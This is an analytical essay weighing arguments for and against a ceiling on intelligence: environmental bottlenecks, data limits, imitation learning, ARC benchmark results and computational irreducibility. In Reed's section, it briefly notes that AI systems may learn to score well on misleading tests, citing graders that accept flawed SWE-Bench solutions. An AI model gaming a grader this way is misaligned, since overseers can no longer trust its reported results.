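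The details of the game also support Chollet. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, reports that the crowd played far better than its members' individual abilities would suggest, and that until after the 51st move Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who collected the best ideas from an online forum and from stronger players. She arranged them in a public tree of possible moves and replies, so that people didn't waste time on lines others had already refuted. Between moves 10 and 50, the crowd played her recommendation every time. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily won an earlier game in which the public was organised differently.

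Nielsen notes that Kasparov read his opponents' public discussions and had help from strong players and chess programs, so the match is weak evidence about how much a single mind can do without support. It is better evidence for Chollet's claim that the way people organise their knowledge makes a large difference. But a more intelligent machine could also use good organisation, and perhaps improve it.

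### Whether the environment is the bottleneck

Chollet's best example of the bottleneck is a gifted person born 10,000 years ago. This person would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Even with a brain as good as Isaac Newton's, they would not have invented calculus. Chollet grants that most people now have better opportunities, but he sees no sign that these opportunities exceed what their brains can handle.

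The example shows that the environment matters, because it changes the environment and keeps the brain the same. Testing whether the brain matters too requires keeping the environment the same and changing the brain. Psychologists have come close to doing this by raising chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the chimpanzees learned to talk as a child does.

Yudkowsky's chimpanzee test is especially awkward for Chollet, because chimpanzees also learn from one another and belong to a larger system. Yudkowsky parodies the argument by asking how any superior chimpanzee could expand its economy faster than the forest produces food. Humans did so by growing their own food. People began to farm at about the time Chollet's imaginary person was born, so human brains were already changing the environment that limited this person.

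Chollet has a possible answer, because he says only that the environment is the bottleneck now. Chimpanzees may be limited by their brains and modern humans by their opportunities, without any inconsistency. Similarly, a larger pump empties a pond faster only until the pump can handle all the water that the pipe carries. Chollet's answer depends on whether humans have reached the point where a better brain would make no difference without a better environment.

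Yudkowsky asks whether Chollet expects technology to be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. If he doesn't, people haven't yet taken every opportunity that their environment offers. A more capable mind might take the remaining opportunities faster, even if they can be taken only in sequence because each invention makes the next one possible. People have also missed some opportunities for a very long time. They had cloth and fire for thousands of years before anyone flew in a hot-air balloon in 1783. Chollet could say that the missing idea was part of the cultural environment, but somebody had to think of it, and a better thinker might have done so earlier.

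Chollet also appeals to the history of science. He says that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, with better tools and more researchers, yet progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of the essay in a 2017 blog post, but not with this argument. He thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. Quantum physics, for example, helps engineers build computers, which then help physicists. He also thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

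Neither writer gives a unit of scientific progress, so it is hard to say who is right about its pace. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has not sped up, but he blames the way people organise research. He adds that each new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas a machine could copy another machine's knowledge. He also allows that physics may be running out of discoveries. Better minds would speed up science if it is slow because people learn slowly and cooperate badly, but not if little remains to discover. A steady rate of progress is compatible with both explanations, so it can't show that the environment is the bottleneck.

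### Problems that don't allow free practice

The best answer to the AlphaGo Zero example is that Go is unusually easy to practise. It has exact rules, a computer can play both sides, and the final position shows who won. Most real problems have none of these features. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, but a company's directors can't practise running it that way, and they may wait years to find out whether a decision was good.

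Reed (2026) makes an argument of this kind about current AI in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He is responding to the prediction that AI systems will soon take over AI research and then, without leaving the data centre, become far better than humans at everything. Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that practice requires a supply of real problems.

Reed considers programming a special case because the internet contains the work itself, in the form of code. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. A model that learns from these is like a chess program that has studied commentary instead of games. Reed thinks that AI would have learned to program slowly if the internet had never existed, and that most tasks are in that situation now. Greater sample efficiency, which means needing less experience to reach a given level of skill, wouldn't help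 if the relevant experience doesn't exist in a form a company can use.

Reed also doubts that simulations can replace real problems. A system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation of the task is accurate, so it may only learn to score well on a misleading test. His title comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, he reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by choosing among real products, and Reed thinks that no simulator, however intelligent, could work out their choices in advance. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that Ludwig von Mises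 made it first.

Like Chollet, Reed holds that a mind can't become much more capable in isolation. But Reed says superintelligence is possible, and he expects it to come through the slow and expensive use of AI across the economy.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trains it. A network that has learned chess is poor at Go, but the same learning algorithm can master either game. Human learning is an even better example, because evolution shaped it for life on the savanna and people now use it to study string theory. So if automated researchers invent an algorithm that learns from as little experience as people do, it will probably work on real jobs even if they developed it on digital ones. They could check this by testing it on many kinds of software and a few real-world tasks.

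The AI would still have to learn each job, but it might do so quickly. Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from about 300 years of experience. It forecasts that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid, software-driven improvement in AI research. Forethought also says there could be delays, because companies may refuse to share their data and new techniques will be harder for AI to learn at first, when little has been written about them.

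Reed answers that nobody can tell which learning algorithm is best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. This is a reasonable worry, and no one has yet shown that an algorithm developed entirely on digital tasks learns real jobs as efficiently as people do. But human learning is strong evidence that an algorithm can work far outside the conditions that produced it. Human learning also weakens the point about customers, because human entrepreneurs don't know what people will buy either, and they learn by selling things. A more capable entrepreneur, human or artificial, could learn more from the same sales.

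Driving shows how much remains uncertain. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars took decades to develop because a car can't safely make mistakes on public roads as fast as a program can lose at chess. Yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's sixteen or so years of moving about in the world. Current machines need a great deal of contact with real roads, but it is possible to learn to drive with much less.

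### A ceiling or a slower climb

Chollet writes that the environment "puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be", even one with a superhuman brain. The same essay allows that civilisation may eventually produce "artificial brains with greater intelligence than that of a single human". These statements are consistent if the limit rises as civilisation advances, in which case it isn't a ceiling on ability. A person born 10,000 years ago faced a lower limit than people do now, and people in the future may face a higher one.

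The argument still shows that a better brain needs knowledge, tools and real experience before it can do much, and that some of this experience takes time to gather. This affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. At the 10% gains in Chalmers's example, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations of machines. That would take about four years if each generation took a month, but 490 years if each had to spend ten years learning from the world. Chalmers claims that superintelligence would follow within decades, so slow learning could make his premise false even if superintelligence remained possible.

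Ten years per generation is only an illustration. Many copies of a system could work in different places and share what they learn, which would shorten the wait. But copies can't speed up an inherently slow experiment. Transformer gives the example of medicines against ageing, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work. Such delays will affect some fields much more than others, and may hardly affect theorem proving.

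The claim that intelligence depends on its environment implies a ceiling only if the environment can't become much richer or people already learn nearly everything they can from it. The examples of the octopus, the feral child and the person born 10,000 years ago don't establish either condition.

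## How much any learner can get from limited data

Human intelligence might be near a ceiling if people already learn almost everything they can from the available data. The economist Noah Smith takes this possibility seriously in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* on Noahpinion. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely advanced model with infinite computing power can't extract more than the data contain.

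### A limit that no learner can avoid

Suppose someone wants to know how often a coin lands heads, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. The number of flips this takes is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01²

where p is the coin's true probability of heads, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. For a coin that is close to fair, n is about 9,600. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many flips. A more intelligent observer needs just as many, because the number of heads already contains everything that the flips reveal about the coin. Statisticians have proved that no unbiased estimate is more precise than the plain proportion of heads.

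The calculation assumes, however, that the observer starts with no useful knowledge of the coin and can only flip it. Someone who knows that every coin in a box lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time can tell which kind a coin is, with 95% reliability, after fewer than 300 flips. A learner's assumptions before seeing the data are called a prior, and a good prior greatly reduces the amount of data the learner needs. But if the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, this observer's prior rules out the right answer, and no number of flips will lead to it.

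Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program that relies heavily on priors. It uses built-in pattern-matchers to guide a search for short programs that fit its data, and has no neural network. One version rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements. It needs so little data partly because its designers had already decided what kind of answer it should look for.

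A learner can also need less data by choosing better observations. For example, a plumber might have to find the one blocked section in a pipe of 1,000 sections, with a tap at the end of each section that shows whether water gets that far. Trying the taps in order takes about 500 tries on average. Starting in the middle and halving the possibilities each time takes at most ten. No method can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers distinguish only 512 cases. A plumber who already halves the possibilities has no room to improve, while one who tries the taps in order could learn to manage with about one-fiftieth as many tries. The same limit applies to both, so the existence of a limit doesn't show whether people are close to it.

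### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet's later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), makes the ceiling claim more exact by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because the person had to learn the game, but we can't infer it from the skill of a program whose designers wrote the strategy into it.

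At the core of his formula is a ratio:

GD / (P + E)

- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of a task's solution that the training examples don't already supply.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training starts.
- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant information that the system receives during training.

The full measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks and over the courses of training a system might receive. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 2. The other has the same priors but needs experience of 0.5, so its ratio is 1 and it is half as intelligent on this task. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, because Chollet defines them using Kolmogorov complexity.

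*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to learning efficiency, a single ratio, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency is useful for the ceiling claim because one can at least ask what the highest possible efficiency would be.

### "Making the ball rounder"

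In March 2026 Chollet argued in social media posts, quoted by Noahpinion, that this highest efficiency is not far away. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and rejects the idea that future AI could have an IQ of 10,000. He compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little difference. He grants that smart people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools outside the brain.

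A learner's ability can keep growing even if its conversion ratio has reached a ceiling. Good electric motors already turn more than 90% of the power they draw into motion, so no future motor can be much more efficient, but a larger motor with the same efficiency can pull a heavier load. Chollet's ratio counts priors and experience as inputs, so a machine that started with far more knowledge and gathered far more experience could become much more capable than any person without having a higher ratio, and so without being more intelligent in his terms. It might well still qualify as superintelligent by the usual definition, which concerns what a system can do.

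The claim that people are near the optimum also needs evidence, and the posts that Smith quotes don't give a figure for either the optimum or human performance. A year earlier, Smith had suggested that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at extracting patterns from sparse data and using them to form judgements. He thought this would explain why AI had become much better at mathematics and programming while chatbots hardly seemed more intelligent in conversation. He also observed that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch.

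A simpler explanation is that choosing lunch is easy. Even a perfect judge of restaurants could improve only slightly on a sensible friend's suggestion, however far human judgement was from the maximum. Ordinary conversation is also a poor way to detect greater intelligence, because the listener has to recognise that an answer is better.

### People and machines on the ARC tests

The best-known comparison of human and machine learning uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in a 2019 paper. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge that is close to innate in people, so that a system can't make up for slow learning by knowing more facts.

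Towell's April 2026 reply to Chollet's posts, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that people are close to the optimum in sample efficiency. It cites as evidence a human score of about 85% on ARC and much lower scores for AI systems that have far more data and computing power. That evidence is now out of date, since ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. The argument was weak even when people were ahead, because they could outperform AI systems and still be far from the optimum.

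In a post that Willison reproduces, Chollet describes the original test as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He thinks a high score shows that a system has some of this ability, but is little evidence of how close the system is to a human.

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test made up of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people, so a system that finishes a level by trying everything loses most of the credit. People can solve all the puzzles. When the test came out, Chollet said that even the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

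The lead lasted about six months. ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that presents the puzzle to the model, manages what the model has in view and carries out its actions. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize uses its score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, roughly its working notes.

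The gap of 37 percentage points matters for Chollet's argument because he lists memory among the advantages machines have besides intelligence, yet on his own foundation's test, better memory handling made the same model look like a far more efficient learner. He could answer that this supports him, because it shows how much an external aid can help a mind.

The higher score shows that a machine can work out an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as people need, but it doesn't show that Astra's learning ratio matches a human's. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of text before it played the games, and Chollet's formula counts the relevant parts of that training as priors or experience. People bring a childhood and a long evolutionary history to the same games, and nobody knows how to measure that background and Astra's training on one scale.

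However, ARC scores cannot show that people are near the optimum, because the tests use human performance as their standard. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. On such a scale, a learner ten times as efficient as people would get the same top score as one that only matched them.

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues instead compare language models with an ideal system that abstracts the key features of data flawlessly and predicts everything that isn't random, as Zenil explains in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). They call this superintelligence. People fall short of it by definition, but the definition doesn't establish by how much.

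For simple problems, researchers can calculate the ideal answer and compare people's answers with it. The psychologist Ward Edwards did this in the 1960s with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue and the other the reverse. Suppose someone draws twelve chips from one bag, putting each back before the next draw, and gets eight reds and four blues. Each surplus red multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, so four of them bring the odds to about 30 to 1, or 97%. People typically put the probability between 70% and 80%. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which is what a little more than one surplus red would justify, so people were using about a third of the evidence. The task is artificial, and people may do much better at things they have practised all their lives, but here their judgement was far from the ideal.

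### What a notebook cannot do

Towell disputes Chollet's claim that people can get most of a machine's advantages from tools. He argues that a notebook or a database increases how much a person can store, but not how many things they can relate to one another at once, which he puts at about seven. A person can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still think about only a handful at a time, and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them.

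Such patterns do exist. Imagine a light that is on whenever an odd number of twenty switches are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any nineteen doesn't help predict whether the light is on. Someone who studied the switches seven at a time could take notes for years without finding the rule. But someone who thought of counting the switches that are up would find it in minutes, with a pencil and no special memory. So Towell is right that a notebook alone won't reveal the pattern, but goes too far in suggesting that people can't handle such a pattern even with a notebook. A notebook lets people check almost any pattern they have thought of. Thinking of the pattern is the difficult part, and going through the alternatives one by one is hopeless when 500 variables contain about 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven.

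Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on many interactions among its parts, and biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades. AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from structures that laboratories had already determined and published. Biologists had access to the same data, but a different kind of learner got much more out of them. This counts against the view that people extract nearly everything that can be learned from the data.

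AlphaFold is not generally intelligent, and people built it, so Chollet could count it among the external tools that extend human thought. The ceiling claim would then be about people working with machines that find patterns no person can find. That is much weaker than the claim about individual minds, and it would allow for a generally intelligent machine that can also find such patterns.

In an article republished by Asia Times, Smith raises a related objection to Chollet's assumption that groups of people with ordinary tools can approach what AI achieves in science. Smith argues that each member of a group has to notice patterns alone and then put them into words for the others. Some patterns may be too diffuse for this but still regular enough for a machine to exploit. Smith calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example, since researchers never found simple laws that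 describe it and language models now produce it fluently. Language is an imperfect example because children also learn to speak without being able to state the rules, so human brains can evidently absorb this cloud law too. Proteins are a better example, because no one has an intuitive feel for how a chain of amino acids will fold.

### More thought or more data

The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limit intelligence "no matter its substrate", and appeals to the scaling laws of language models. These are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as it grows and sees more text. A common form is

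L = A/N^α + B/D^β + C

where L is the average prediction error, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. If D stays the same, making the model larger shrinks only the first term. Even an infinitely large model would be left with the error B/D^β + C. The essay compares a larger model to more thinking and a larger dataset to more observation, and concludes that extra thinking soon brings less than extra observation would.

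It illustrates the point with a choice between having all of the next fifty years' research papers now and having an IQ of 200, or even 400. Many people would take the papers. But someone has to write them, and the choice doesn't show how many of their discoveries a much better thinker could make from today's evidence.

The scaling laws can't show that human learners are near a limit either. They show that today's models would reach one if their data stopped growing, but their constants describe a particular way of learning, and a better algorithm would have different ones. People become fluent from far less text, which proves that better algorithms exist. In the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that a bigger model or a higher IQ gets more out of the same data, and maintains only that the returns diminish.

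### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* argues the opposite, that people waste most of the information in their data. In the essay's story, a civilisation of exceptionally intelligent people sees the stars begin to flash in patterns. They eventually realise that their universe is a simulation and that the flashes are pictures from outside it, and they work out a great deal about the outside world's physics from very few pictures. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory at that stage.

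A single photograph contains millions of bits, while the equations of general relativity take up a few lines. An ideal learner, such as one using Solomonoff induction, could in principle identify a short theory from a modest number of bits, provided that the competing theories predict different bits.

The blogger titotal argued in 2023 that a few video frames of a falling apple fit far too many theories, and that a learner who prefers simple explanations would have no reason to choose general relativity. A rough calculation supports this. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Under Newton's law, gravity is slightly stronger lower down, but over that distance this shifts the apple by less than the width of an atom compared with a constant pull. The correction from general relativity is also smaller than an atom.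 A pixel might cover a millimetre, so the camera wouldn't record either difference, and no amount of intelligence could recover them from the frames.

This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because he said only that a superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration. But that claim is weak, since an ideal learner of Solomonoff's kind considers every computable theory before it has seen any data. A superintelligence would need other observations to know that general relativity is true.

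A more intelligent learner could, however, choose where to look. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, so the crucial data had been available for more than fifty years when general relativity explained the drift in 1915. *Limits to Learning* plays down Einstein's part, arguing that he lived in a culture that already had Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light, and that these ideas happened to combine in his brain first. A commenter agrees that Einstein couldn't have done it a thousand years earlier, but denies that any educated contemporary could have done the same. If the commenter is right, minds that differ only as much as human minds do can get very different amounts out of the same evidence. Even if the essay is right, one person still had to combine the ideas,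 and a mind that had absorbed all of them and kept trying combinations might not have needed half a century.

### Whether imitation limits the imitator

A separate argument for a ceiling applies to machines that learn from human work. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. According to this argument, such training can at best produce a perfect imitation of a person, so a model can never surpass the people it learns from. If so, AI would stop near the human level even if much more capable minds were possible.

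The argument leaves out the difference between producing a text and predicting it, which Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023). Suppose an author multiplies the primes 83 and 89 and writes "7,387 = 83 × 89". A model given "7,387 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest, which is much harder than multiplying them, and for large enough numbers no one knows a practical way to do it. A chemist can write down the result of an experiment after reading an instrument, but a model that predicts the result beforehand has to work it out from the chemistry. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities that none of the writers had.

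This removes the supposed upper limit, but it doesn't guarantee that any model will surpass the people whose writing it was trained on. A model that can't factor a number makes a poor prediction and goes on to the next word. A model that can answer more accurately than a writer will still predict the writer's mistakes if it assigns them a high probability, so developers have to find a way to get its best answer instead of the most typical one.

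Imitation can also cancel out individual errors. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split equally among three different mistakes. A program that learns from these players will find the best move 40% of the time if it copies one of them at random, but every time if it always chooses the most common move.

In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can surpass the people it learns from. They trained models on chess games between players below a certain rating, then made the models favour their most probable moves instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 became stronger than any of those players, but a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. The researchers attributed the difference to the variety of the data, since averaging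 across players helps only when they make different mistakes.

Many weak players can train a stronger one, but averaging their moves can't produce a good move that none of them would consider. A model can do somewhat better than an average by combining knowledge that no one person has all of, such as a technique from one field and a problem from another. *Limits to Learning* says that people make most of their own discoveries this way, by recombining what they have copied, and that anyone who has copied everything useful has to go on by trial and error.

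David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that existing human data cannot capture new theorems and technologies. They argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They suggest that a system that had learned to reason by imitating people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one that imitated people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Either system would have needed contact with the world to discover its teachers' mistakes.

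Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then produced a hundred million more by trying out steps in a program that checks whether each one is valid. An earlier system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver and Sutton don't deny that imitation is a useful start, but they argue that there is a limit to how much a system can learn from it.

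By 2026, AI models had solved mathematical problems for which there was no written human solution to copy. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers, and that the main idea came from the model. Mathematicians then verified the solution. According to Noahpinion, another model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. These results show that a system can start from human work and go beyond what its teachers knew, at least in mathematics, where checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. They don't show how far imitation alone would have taken the models, because the newest ones have also practised by trial and error.

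## Processes that no intelligence can predict or solve by shortcut

A learner can have all the data it needs and still be unable to work out what will happen. If parts of the world are unpredictable for every mind, a mind far more capable than a human one might do little better than people do. Three different barriers could have this effect:

- Computational irreducibility is the property of a process whose outcome nobody can find faster than by running it step by step, even with perfect knowledge of the rules and the starting state.
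- Chaos is the rapid growth of small differences. Someone who knows the rules but measures the starting state slightly wrong will soon be making useless forecasts.
- Computational hardness is a steep rise in the work that a problem takes as the problem gets larger. It affects puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, as well as predictions.

Irreducible processes, chaotic processes and hard problems are easy to confuse. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, reports the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that even a superintelligence would face irreducibility, then offers the weather as an example because it is chaotic. A process can be both irreducible and chaotic, but the remedies differ. A faster computer can run an irreducible process further in the same time, but it doesn't help much with a chaotic one unless somebody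 also measures the starting state better. For a hard problem, a good approximation may make the extra computing unnecessary.

### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour read 100, 011, 010 or 001. Otherwise it becomes 0. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

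```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of the third row, for example, is 0 because the three cells above it are all 1. The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues so irregularly that Wolfram's software has used Rule 30 to generate random numbers.

Under Rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A block of 101 ones therefore loses a cell at each end with every step, so we can tell that it disappears at step 51 without working through the steps. Wolfram suspects that most automata with random-looking behaviour have no such shortcut. If he is right about Rule 30, the only way to find the middle cell of the millionth row is to work out the rows before it.

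In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram uses his Principle of Computational Equivalence to explain why some processes can't be predicted by shortcut. The principle holds that almost any behaviour that isn't obviously simple corresponds to "a computation of equivalent sophistication". If it is true, a brain trying to predict Rule 30 is computationally no more sophisticated than Rule 30 itself, and has no general way to work out the rule's behaviour faster than the rule produces it. The principle is a conjecture about nature, and Wolfram accepts that some aspect of it could turn out to be false.

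Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence implies a kind of maximum, since no system could be more computationally sophisticated than a brain. But he also concludes that people are "no more sophisticated than all sorts of simple programs". Being equivalent to simple programs can't show that humans are near the limit at anything they find difficult.

### What a bigger brain would gain

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), Wolfram asks what a mind with far more neurons than the human brain's roughly 100 billion could do. He argues that brains cope with an irreducible world because every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let one predict something about the process without following every step. Even in Rule 30, every row from the third on begins with 110, because 001 and 011 both produce a 1, while 110 and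 111 both produce a 0. So one can tell how the millionth row begins without working out the other rows.

Wolfram thinks a bigger brain could use more of these pockets. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words each, and he thinks a larger brain might handle millions of words or concepts. More working memory would let it follow more deeply nested sentences and reach higher levels of abstraction. It might also know enough about distant fields to notice analogies between them that no person could.

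Wolfram writes that full computational irreducibility "will always in effect ultimately overpower" bigger brains. Minds with such brains would be poor at running long programs in their heads, and he suspects that some very abstract formal systems would baffle anything that works like a brain. He also expects that a mind with the same architecture as ours would still have a single train of thought and arrive at the same core laws of physics we have.

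The writer most closely associated with irreducibility doesn't believe in a ceiling at the human level. He says people tend to hope their minds are at the top of what is possible, but thinks it is "pretty clear this isn't true".

Wolfram's argument doesn't establish how much a bigger brain would achieve. There could be infinitely many pockets of computational reducibility, all as dull as the fact that Rule 30's rows begin with 110. Wolfram grants that new knowledge might be too obscure to affect any practical decision, though he expects some of it to become important in surprising ways. His evidence that size matters comes mainly from animals and from artificial neural networks, which gained new abilities as they grew. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the next increase in size would bring.

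### Predicting only the broad outline

People rarely need to know the state of every cell in a cellular automaton. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether ignoring the details makes cellular automata easier to predict. They grouped neighbouring cells, gave each group a single value and looked for a simpler rule that the groups would follow exactly.

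Rule 146 is a good example because it produces patterns that seem random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. When they treated three steps of Rule 146 as one, the groups followed Rule 128. This works because three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row. Every solid block therefore shrinks at both ends, whatever surrounds it, and one can predict when it will vanish while knowing nothing about the other cells.

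Israeli and Goldenfeld found groupings of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules, but the simplified rule can be about as complex as the original. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew had been proved irreducible. Its only easy simplification was trivial, predicting that the sequence 01010 won't appear after the start because the rule never produces it. Nobody had proved that Rule 146 was irreducible. Their results show that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but they don't show that most such processes have useful ones.

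The search failed for 16 rules, including Rule 30. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a much faster method and uses it to check every way of turning one of the 256 rules into another by grouping up to seven cells. This second search found 56 new simplifications, but none for those 16 rules. Larger groups might still work, since neither search covered them.

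The physical world often seems more like Rule 146 than Rule 30. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office with about 10²⁵ air molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer ignores the individual molecules and forecasts the temperature. A more capable mind would predict the molecules no better than the engineer, but it might discover other large-scale features worth forecasting.

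### How far ahead one can predict a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, a small error grows by the same factor in each equal period of time. The furthest ahead that a forecast remains useful is about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- δ is the error in the first measurement.
- Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can accept.
- λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, a growth rate (λ) of about 0.35 per day. If a forecaster measures to within 0.1 degrees and can accept an error of 3.2 degrees, the forecast lasts ten days, because the error reaches that limit after five doublings. With instruments a thousand times as precise, the forecast lasts about 30 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about 20 more.

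A more intelligent forecaster might reduce the initial error by combining measurements better, or build a better model. But each extra day of forecast would require errors to shrink by the same factor again, so even enormous improvements would extend the forecast only modestly.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked out an example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He imagined a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Because the discs are curved, two balls on slightly different paths bounce off at different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold before the next collision. A gap the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

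5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres

after 12 bounces. By then one ball could hit the centre of a disc that the other misses completely. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from doing much better by fixing the ball's position more precisely, since its velocity would then become less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, with any equipment, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

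The limit of 12 bounces caps what any intelligence can gain from predicting the ball's path, but people with ordinary equipment are far below it. By the same formula, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre has an error of 1.25 centimetres after three bounces, a quarter of the limit, and more than 6 centimetres after four. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras or more precise machining might predict better than people after eight bounces.

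### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

According to the formula, a forecaster can always gain more time by measuring more precisely. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in measuring a small gust spoils the forecast of a cloud, which soon spoils the forecast of a storm. Each improvement in measurement would then add less forecasting time than the one before.

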